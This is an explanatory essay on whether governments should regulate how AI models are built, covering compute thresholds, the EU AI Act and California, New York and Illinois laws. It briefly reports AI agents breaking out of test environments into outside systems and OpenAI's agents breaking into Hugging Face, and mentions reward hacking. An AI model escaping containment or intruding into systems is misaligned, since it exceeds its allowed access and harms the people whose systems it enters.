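# Should governments regulate how AI models are built? Size, architecture and training methods

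## What it means to regulate how a model is built

Laws on artificial intelligence can apply at many stages of its development and use. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) identify seven: chip makers, cloud computing companies, suppliers of data, developers of AI models, companies that deploy applications, supporting platforms and end users. According to their paper, American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as deepfakes and biased decision-making.

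Regulating how a model is built means setting rules for how much computation goes into training, how large the model is, how its parts connect, and what data and procedures its engineers use. Developers can also face separate rules about what they sell and to whom. Supporters of rules on building think a sufficiently capable model is dangerous as soon as it exists, because someone can steal it or it can act badly before any customer uses it. In their view, a law that applies only after a harmful use comes too late. Opponents see a model as a general-purpose tool and want the law to regulate how people use it.

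### The parts of a model

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a model as a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a certain way, called the architecture. When someone sends a language model a sentence, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a row of numbers. The computer then multiplies and adds these numbers with the parameters, layer by layer, to produce a score for every token that might come next. The architecture determines how many layers there are, how they connect, and which parameters are used. Nearly all large language models use some version of the transformer architecture, which dates from 2017.

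A model's parameters start out random, and so do its predictions. During training, the computer takes a passage from the training data, predicts each token from the ones before it, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call this first, very large run pre-training, and most of a model's knowledge comes from it.

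Choosing the training data is also part of designing a model, and it takes a lot of work. For Llama 3, a family of models released in 2024, Meta's engineers wrote filters to drop adult sites and pages full of personal information, removed duplicate documents, and deleted lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. They trained small models on different mixtures of text to predict which mixture would suit the large one. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024), the final mixture was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent computer code and 8 percent multilingual text.

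After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training includes any changes developers make to the parameters after that point. Meta, for example, trained its model on examples of good answers and then on preferences between answers, in several rounds, and added skills such as using software tools. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

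Once training stops, the parameters stay fixed and people use the model, which is called inference. Inference also takes computation for every question, and a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers uses more.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it ran at that speed for a week.

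For most language models a short formula gives a usable estimate without any record of the chips:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived this approximation for transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still treats it as standard.

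The 6 is the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. A parameter is a multiplier. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies one incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. It then works backward through the layers to find out how to adjust them. This takes about twice as much computation because, as *CWM* (2025), a report on an openly released coding model, explains, the backward pass produces two sets of results. One set gives the effect of each parameter on the error, which the computer uses directly to adjust that parameter. The other gives the effect of each layer's inputs on the error, which the computer uses to work out the adjustments for the layer before. Each set takes two operations per parameter, so the backward pass adds four to the forward pass's two, for a total of six.

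This count leaves out the work a transformer does to compare each token with the earlier tokens in the passage. That work grows with the length of the passage. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because it stays small as long as the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) is well above one-twelfth of the passage length in tokens.

The formula has already found its way into regulation. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines that help companies work out whether their models meet the compute thresholds under the EU's AI Act, accepts it for some large "dense" language models, meaning models in which every parameter works on every token. Companies may use other methods, and their estimates may be off by 30 percent. (A footnote in the guidelines repeats the one-twelfth condition but applies it to the number of parameters where Kaplan and colleagues apply it to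 the width. Any modern language model passes that version thousands of times over, so it looks like a slip.)

Two models from 2024, both long since overtaken, show how the formula behaves.

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

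Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so the formula uses all 405 billion parameters, and the result agrees with the figure Meta published. One A100 running at top speed would take about 200,000 weeks to do the same computation.

DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, is two-thirds larger than Meta's model, but training it took less than a tenth of the compute, mostly because its architecture is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token to the few that score highest for it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives the number of parameters active for each token as 37 billion out of 671 billion. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly suggest that DeepSeek's training run was bigger than Meta's. Meta's engineers decided against a mixture of experts because they expected a dense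 model to train more stably.

A law that ranked models by size would therefore put these two in the opposite order from one that ranked them by training compute.

The definition of "training" is partly a legal decision. The European Commission wants companies to count, as a general rule, all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial examples for private use and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes compute used to test the finished model, to run exploratory experiments that only inform the engineers, or to train a parent model whose outputs are used to train the new one. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measures only pre-training, that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and that fine-tuning usually adds about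 1 percent to the total, though that figure describes models from 2024 and earlier.

DeepSeek-V3 fits that description by its reported figures. Post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2 percent. But the company distilled part of the model's reasoning skill from another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, and the total excludes the hours spent training R1. A model's reported training compute can therefore leave out compute used to train another model it learned from.

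### Triggers, requirements and caps

A law can impose duties on developers whose models have certain design features, require or prohibit a design feature, or cap one. What a developer must do to comply differs greatly among the three.

A trigger is a rule that imposes duties on developers whose models have a certain property, often a certain amount of training compute. The duties might include notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or guarding it against theft, but the developer can still build what it likes. The number that triggers the duties is called a threshold. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly as an "initial filter" that brings models to a regulator's attention. They think compute is too crude a measure to determine, on its own, which precautions a model ultimately needs.

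A requirement or prohibition constrains how developers build a model. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, point to Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which sets a standard for the "statistical properties" of the data that developers of certain systems may use. They also consider a strict ban on racial variables, which works badly despite its appeal. A model can produce the same discrimination by using zip codes, which correlate with race, and the ban may stop developers from finding and correcting the bias.

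A cap is a limit that nobody may exceed, such as a maximum number of FLOP for any training run or a maximum number of parameters for any model. A threshold only triggers extra requirements for developers whose models exceed it, though people easily confuse the two because both are numbers in a statute. Of the two models in the table, only Llama 3.1 405B exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act. A threshold at that level requires Meta to do some extra work, whereas a cap would have forbidden it to train the model at all. A cap of 500 billion parameters would instead have forbidden DeepSeek-V3 and allowed Llama 3.1 405B.

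Mistakes in setting thresholds and caps also differ in how much harm they do. A misplaced threshold burdens a harmless model with tests and paperwork, or lets a dangerous one through unexamined. A misplaced cap can prevent the harmless model from being built, losing its benefits. Capping a quantity therefore requires better evidence that it tracks danger than using it as a threshold for scrutiny does.

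### Design, performance and management standards

Once drafters have decided whom a law covers, they still have to decide what kind of duty to impose. Regulators of factories, food and aircraft have faced the same choice for decades. *Rule Design* (Coglianese, 2024) classifies the options by whether a rule specifies the means or the end, and whether it targets one cause of harm or the whole problem.

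A design standard specifies the equipment or methods a firm must use. The Open Casebook teaching site describes a rule requiring polluters to install a particular kind of scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gas. An inspector can check whether the scrubber is installed. Coglianese thinks such rules suit hazards that are stable, well understood and much the same from firm to firm. Where firms differ, some pay for equipment that does little good, and none has much reason to look for anything better.

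A performance standard specifies the result a firm must achieve. A factory owner, for example, may meet an emissions limit with a scrubber, a cleaner fuel or a shorter working day. This leaves room for invention, but it works only if the regulator can measure the result. Otherwise firms find ways to comply with the wording of the standard without achieving its purpose.

A management standard requires a firm to run and document a process for finding and controlling its own risks. Food processors in many countries must do this under HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), in which each company studies where contamination could enter its operations and draws up a plan to prevent it. Coglianese and Lazer developed the idea in *Management-Based Regulation*, using case studies in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. This approach suits cases where no single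 solution fits every firm and results are hard to measure. But staff can fill in the forms and change nothing, which Coglianese calls "pencil-whipping", and small firms often lack the people to do the analysis properly.

Under liability, a firm receives no instructions but must pay when an accident happens. Coglianese notes that liability usually serves as a backstop to all of these approaches.

Coglianese and Crum apply this scheme to AI and firmly favor management standards. They argue that regulators know less about models than developers do, and that models differ too much and change too fast for anyone to specify the right design in advance. Performance tests work for a car's AI braking system, which has one job, but much less well for a general-purpose model, whose possible bad results are too many to list. As evidence that management rules can succeed, they cite lower toxic emissions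 in American states that made factories plan for pollution prevention, and fewer foodborne illnesses after HACCP. These results are encouraging, but they concern hazards that chemists and food scientists already knew how to recognize. An AI developer may have to plan for abilities it has not yet discovered in its own model, so it is not obvious that the method carries over.

Their argument counts against detailed design standards but not against regulating the building stage as such, because the management duties they favor cover training as well as use. For example, a firm might have to run hostile tests on its own model during training, or submit to closer supervision if it uses an architecture or data set with a record of leaking sensitive information. They also allow for a few fixed rules where the right answer is clear, such as requiring a chatbot to refer people to a crisis line when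 they ask how to harm themselves. A single law can combine these approaches, using a compute threshold to decide which developers it covers and a management standard to set what those developers must do.

There are five positions on regulating how models are built. The least restrictive is that law should govern only how AI is used. Supporters of compute thresholds would use training compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Others would set the threshold by what a model can do, or by the developer's revenue or research spending. Some want rules on architecture and training methods, such as a requirement to keep a model's reasoning in a form that people can read. The most restrictive proposals would cap the scale of AI development or slow it down.

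## How current laws and bills set their thresholds

Most laws and proposals on training compute use one of two thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and American state laws use 10^26, ten times as much. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds only the European threshold. The clauses around the threshold can matter as much as this tenfold difference, because they determine whose computation counts, which developers are exempt from the heavier duties, and who can change the threshold later.

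### The European presumption

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that present "systemic risk", a risk particular to the most advanced models and large enough to affect the whole EU market. The European Commission's *Article 51* (July 2026 version) places a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

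The legal test is about capability, and compute serves as evidence of it. Under *Recital 111*, part of the explanatory preamble to the European Union's AI Act, any threshold should be a strong predictor of a model's capabilities and risk.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross. Developers usually know in advance, because they reserve computing capacity long before a large run, as the European Union's *Recital 112* points out. With the notice, the developer may argue that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The developer must prove this, and the classification stands if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations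 for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary, the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a run that went badly, and ended up with a model well behind the leaders, would have a plausible argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It could use this power on a model like DeepSeek-V3, which is below the threshold. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used (or stand-ins for it, such as cost or energy use), the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the number of users. The Act presumes wide reach once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to a model. Röttger,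 Hovy and colleagues (2025) studied reach for the Commission's research service in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. A developer that objects to a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

A lower threshold determines which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's guidelines set it at an indicative 10^23 FLOP, for models that can generate language, images or video. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Developers of models above 10^23 FLOP must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models in the systemic-risk class must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15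 million, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Commission's full enforcement powers began in August 2026.

### The executive order and SB 1047

In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to give the federal government information about any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including their training plans, security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. All these thresholds were provisional, pending definitions from the Secretary of Commerce.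 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By then California had tried to pass a much stricter law with the same compute threshold. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and have a way to shut the model down completely, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Yearly audits would have followed.

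Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and gave two main reasons. One was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The other was that the bill would have applied strict standards to the basic functions of a large model, regardless of where people used it or whether they used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

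These reasons support different changes to the law. If small models can be dangerous, the law might need a lower threshold or a test of capability, either of which could cover more models. If the danger depends on the setting in which a model is used, the law should drop the threshold and regulate uses. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, which they gave in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

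### SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

A year after the veto, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, although the legislature conceded the governor's point about smaller models in a finding that they "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might then need further legislation. The biggest change was that the duties became lighter. SB 53 has no shutdown or audit requirement, and it requires developers to publish and follow safety rules that they largely write themselves.

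The law has two tiers. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and not retaliate against whistleblowers. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

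New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together as rules about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it will apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and give them 72 hours to report an incident. The law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

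*Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of legislation up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. SB 1047, which failed, and SB 53, which became law, fit that pattern. But the survey covers the period before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of test environments and into outside systems.

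### The move towards 10^25

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, published a framework for federal legislation in June 2026 that uses the lower, European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would cover developers whose models require more than this and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research), publish the results and use an outside evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute, in which case a threshold based on capabilities could make sense.

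California moved next, when Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draw up new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. In November, the state's Government Operations Agency followed with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the report's recommendations, which call for the state to set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", with independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The summary, which contains no compute figure, also includes a proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

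On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would amend SB 53. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who read the bill, reports in *RTFB* (2026) that it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. It would also redefine a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Every frontier developer would have to assess its models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and would have 24 hours to report an incident. Large developers would also have state-assigned evaluators working inside the company. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, also notes that the bill would cover more companies and extend to model development.

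Mowshowitz supports AB 1 and thinks that it and SB 27, a second bill that would limit the pace of development, would together put the agency's recommendations into law. But the governor's summary refers to all AI companies, while AB 1 still applies only to those above a compute threshold.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Second criterion | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None; the Commission can also designate models | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
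| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | None | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Shutdown capability, safety protocol, yearly audit | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Publish model facts and report incidents; large developers add a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
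| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar approach to SB 53 | Audits for large developers only | Transparency and incident reports; yearly audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or research spending above $1 billion | Test, publish results, engage outside evaluators | Company proposal, June 2026 |
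| AB 1 (California) | 10^25 | Research spending above $100 million, for the strongest duties | Assess risk before internal use, report within 24 hours; large developers add embedded evaluators | Introduced December 2026 |

### Which computation counts

SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The pre-training falls below the American threshold of 10^26, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes this a frontier model. As developers put more of their effort into post-training, this clause covers models that a count of pre-training alone would miss.

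Under SB 53, a small firm that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it on a few chips does not become a frontier developer, even though the combined total is above the 10^26 threshold. The term covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, so the original developer's compute does not count toward the small firm's total. The same wording may leave a gap. The law combines affiliates' revenue but has no such clause for their compute, so two sister companies that each did half the training could argue that neither had crossed the threshold. A court might well reject that argument, because it must interpret the act liberally in favor of the act's purposes.

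The EU sets its threshold for modified models as a ratio. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, so is the new version. This is a very high bar for large models. A third of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the 10^25 at which a new model is presumed to be in the systemic-risk class. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, used a fixed threshold instead. It would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than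 $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have replaced the compute part of that test.

Synthetic data and distillation are harder to fit into a compute threshold. The EU total includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data but not the compute used to train a parent model, and SB 53 mentions neither practice. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, however few operations it took. This rule covers cheap copies of powerful models, but a regulator has to find out which model was distilled from which, and a developer that has used a rival's outputs without permission is unlikely to disclose it.

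The American texts count "integer or floating-point" operations, while the EU counts only floating-point operations. A developer that found a way to train with integer arithmetic could therefore argue, on a literal reading, that much of its work fell outside the EU total. None of these definitions gives more weight to high-precision operations than to low-precision ones, which chips can perform much faster.

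### What a money test adds

A second criterion based on money narrows a law to companies that can afford to comply, though how much compliance costs small developers is disputed. SB 53 gained its revenue test during drafting. A California State Assembly committee analysis from July 2025 describes the test as a way to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Amendments had raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million by September, according to a second Assembly analysis.

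SB 1047 used a threshold of $100 million in training costs, which fall as chips improve. Nvidia's H100 chip has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If it runs at 40 percent of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. At $1 an hour they cost about $70 million, and the bill would not have covered a model trained with the same amount of compute. The bill would also have raised the threshold with inflation, so developers could have used even more compute without reaching it.

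A revenue threshold can miss developers that spend heavily but earn little. A laboratory with no product and no wealthy parent company might spend $2 billion a year of investors' money on research and train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a safety framework. It would still have to report incidents, but the attorney general could not fine it for failing to do so under the section on civil penalties, which applies only to large developers. Anthropic's framework would cover this laboratory through its spending test, and AB 1 would class it as large.

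The reverse case is a conglomerate with a modest AI division. SB 53 counts the whole group's gross revenue, so the division easily qualifies as a large developer once it trains a big enough model. Anthropic's proposal counts only revenue from AI, and a developer below its revenue threshold has no duties, however much compute it uses. SB 53's two tiers seem better designed here, at least for incident reports, which take little work to file and which a government would want from anyone with a model of that size.

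Some bills don't use compute as a threshold. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, is less worried about any one of these tests than about five or ten more states each writing its own.

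### Who may change the number

Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the European threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block but do not have to approve. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026. SB 1047 would have made California's Government Operations Agency responsible for updating the bill's threshold from 2027.

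SB 53 leaves changes to its definition of a large developer to the legislature. An earlier draft let the attorney general update the definition by regulation, but amendments in September 2025 removed that power and raised the revenue figure. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, considering, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department collected public comments until June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the deadline for its first report. AB 1, which contains a new threshold number, was introduced a few weeks before that deadline.

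The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this arrangement a serious flaw. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law "lacks updateability", since an agency can only report that the definitions are out of date. One argument for the arrangement is that the number determines who has legal duties, and an elected legislature answers for that choice more directly than a department does. Anthropic's framework tries to provide both updateability and accountability, with a yearly agency review of the criteria and safeguards against officials who take too much discretion. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) counts the decision about which companies to cover among the choices that will shape California's system for years.

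### A precedent from export controls

The United States has tried before to keep a computing threshold up to date. During the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers based on their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated this figure from a machine's design, including the number and speed of its processors and how many bits they handled at once. A 1997 law required sellers to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any of about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia.

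Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop with footage of tanks, claiming that the computer's speed had made it subject to weapons controls. President Clinton announced an increase to 6,500 MTOPS that July, then to 12,500 in February 2000, 28,000 that August and 85,000 in January 2001. President Bush raised the threshold to 190,000 a year later, making it 95 times as high as it had been two and a half years earlier. Each increase took effect only after a congressional review period, which was 180 days until Congress shortened it to 60.

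Even after the government raised the MTOPS threshold, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective. One reason was that a buyer could link many small, unrestricted machines into one powerful system. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different formula.

MTOPS measured the speed of a computer for sale, whereas an AI threshold measures the computation used to train a model, so the two will become outdated in somewhat different ways. The export limit faced only upward pressure, because ordinary office computers came to match earlier supercomputers. Cheaper chips also create pressure to raise an AI threshold, since they bring 10^25 FLOP within reach of more companies. But better training methods create pressure to lower it, since they let developers build an equally capable model with less compute,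 which a fixed threshold would then fail to cover. The two developments that Article 51 names can therefore require opposite corrections. AB 1 would lower California's threshold.

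## The case for regulating uses instead of models

Many technologists, investors and legal scholars want governments to regulate how AI models are used instead of how they are built. Developers would be free to choose a model's size, architecture and training methods, and the law would apply when someone used the model. A bank that illegally turned down loan applicants with a model's help, for example, would be held responsible regardless of how much computation went into training the model. Governments would also not have to keep a computing threshold up to date. Supporters make several separate arguments, some much stronger than others.

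### Whether safety is a property of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, an early 2024 essay from AI as Normal Technology, that nobody can call a model safe or dangerous without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. Nothing in that text is malicious, because the harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. So to stop a model from ever writing phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails.

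Disinformation works in a similar way. Even a model that refused to write anything false could summarize true news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading information on social media had 50 times the effect of false information. They conclude that guardrails inside the model will miss harmful requests and block innocent ones. They would put most defenses where attacks arrive, using tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

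*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares models to vehicles. A big Ford pickup driven down a narrow street at 10 miles an hour by an experienced driver is less dangerous than a small Fiat driven at 90 by a teenager. Likewise, a small model in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a huge one kept in a laboratory. But governments regulate how vehicles are built as well as how they are driven. Both the pickup and the Fiat must meet federal standards for brakes and crash protection before anyone can sell them. Frazier and Reddie also support some oversight of how models are built. They want developers to disclose what data they trained on, so that a hospital in rural Africa can tell whether a model has learned mostly from North American records, and they would keep compute as a secondary trigger for closer scrutiny.

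In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed a few exceptions to their argument, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also wrote that their argument was mainly about misuse and applied "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task.

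These exceptions matter more now than they did in 2024. The phishing example depends on a model that writes one email and has no other information. An AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out long tasks, could write the email, build the web page behind it and read the replies, which would give it the context that the model in the example lacked. Narayanan and Kapoor foresaw models that could automate a whole attack, and they wanted independent testers to look for this ability so that defenders would have early warning. However, a law that required such testing would regulate models rather than uses.

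Nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, and supporters of regulating models and of regulating uses draw opposite conclusions from this. Jérémie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some extreme risks come from the model itself and that regulating it one use at a time is a losing game of "whac-a-mole" (openparliament.ca). A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that tests before deployment can't anticipate every tool and setting either, so governments should supervise consequential activities, as they do with driving and medicine. That works where the danger arises in an activity that a government already supervises, such as hospital care, because the government can revoke a hospital's license. It can't use that threat against a criminal gang with a stolen model.

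### Tools and their makers

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop the practice of pre-training a language model and then fine-tuning it, says no one can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never help someone do harm. The same is true, he points out, of a computer or a pen. He thinks the only way to prevent misuse is to give people a narrow, controlled service instead of the full model. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that this would be dangerous, because a few companies would have the full power of the technology and everyone who wanted to compete with them would have a reason to steal it. In a later statement, reproduced in Willison (2024), he adds that if makers were liable for every misuse, only big firms with large legal teams could build such tools.

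Most safety laws, however, don't require a guarantee. Car makers have to fit working brakes even though they can't promise that nobody will use their cars in a robbery. Howard's argument is a strong reason not to hold developers responsible for everything their customers do, but a much weaker reason not to require reasonable precautions, especially against accidents that involve no misuse.

Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, appeals to legal history in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He points out that no single law governs how computers are built, although people who commit crimes with them are liable. American law likewise put no burdens on the developers of TCP/IP, the protocol that carries internet traffic, and has no special rules for making hammers.

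This history is selective. Computer manufacturers must meet limits on radio interference before they can sell their machines in the United States, and the government restricted exports of fast computers for years. Aircraft and medicines need approval in advance because a bad design can kill people before anyone has a chance to sue. Lawmakers have generally left a technology's design alone when they thought it posed little danger, so they still have to decide how dangerous AI models are.

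Perault is more convincing on consumer protection. Laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade have no exception for AI, and a rule about model training doesn't change a fraudster's liability. Prosecutors may only need more money and technical training to enforce these laws. Providing both would be worthwhile whatever else a government decides, but it wouldn't settle what to do about harms that aren't caused by a fraudster.

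François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning tests, objects in particular to limits on size. In November 2023, he compared caps on the size or compute of models to caps on the size of databases or the number of transistors in electronics, and predicted that they would not age well (quoted in Willison, 2023). Officials had to keep raising the American export limit on computers, which supports his prediction. But the prediction is a better argument against a permanent cap than against a threshold that officials revise every year. The comparison with databases is weaker, because a larger database does the same job for more records, while newer and larger language models have gained abilities that earlier ones lacked, such as finding unknown security flaws.

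### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and change. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, distinguishes releasing a model (providing its weights and code) from deploying it (running it as part of a working system). Released weights do nothing until someone deploys them, so he wants the law to cover deployment but not release.

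His reason is that a developer loses control of a model's behavior once the weights are public. Qwen 2 72B, a 2024 model from China, gave the Chinese government's official line on Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs. Outside programmers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the new version contradicted that line. A rule that California's legislators were then considering for SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible until someone else added more than 25 percent of the original computation. A developer responsible for every such version could hardly release its weights.

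The Hugging Face incident gives this argument some further support, because a restriction meant to hinder attackers also hindered a defender. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, its security staff used open models to defend it. According to Platformer, they had to use Chinese ones because the Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release.

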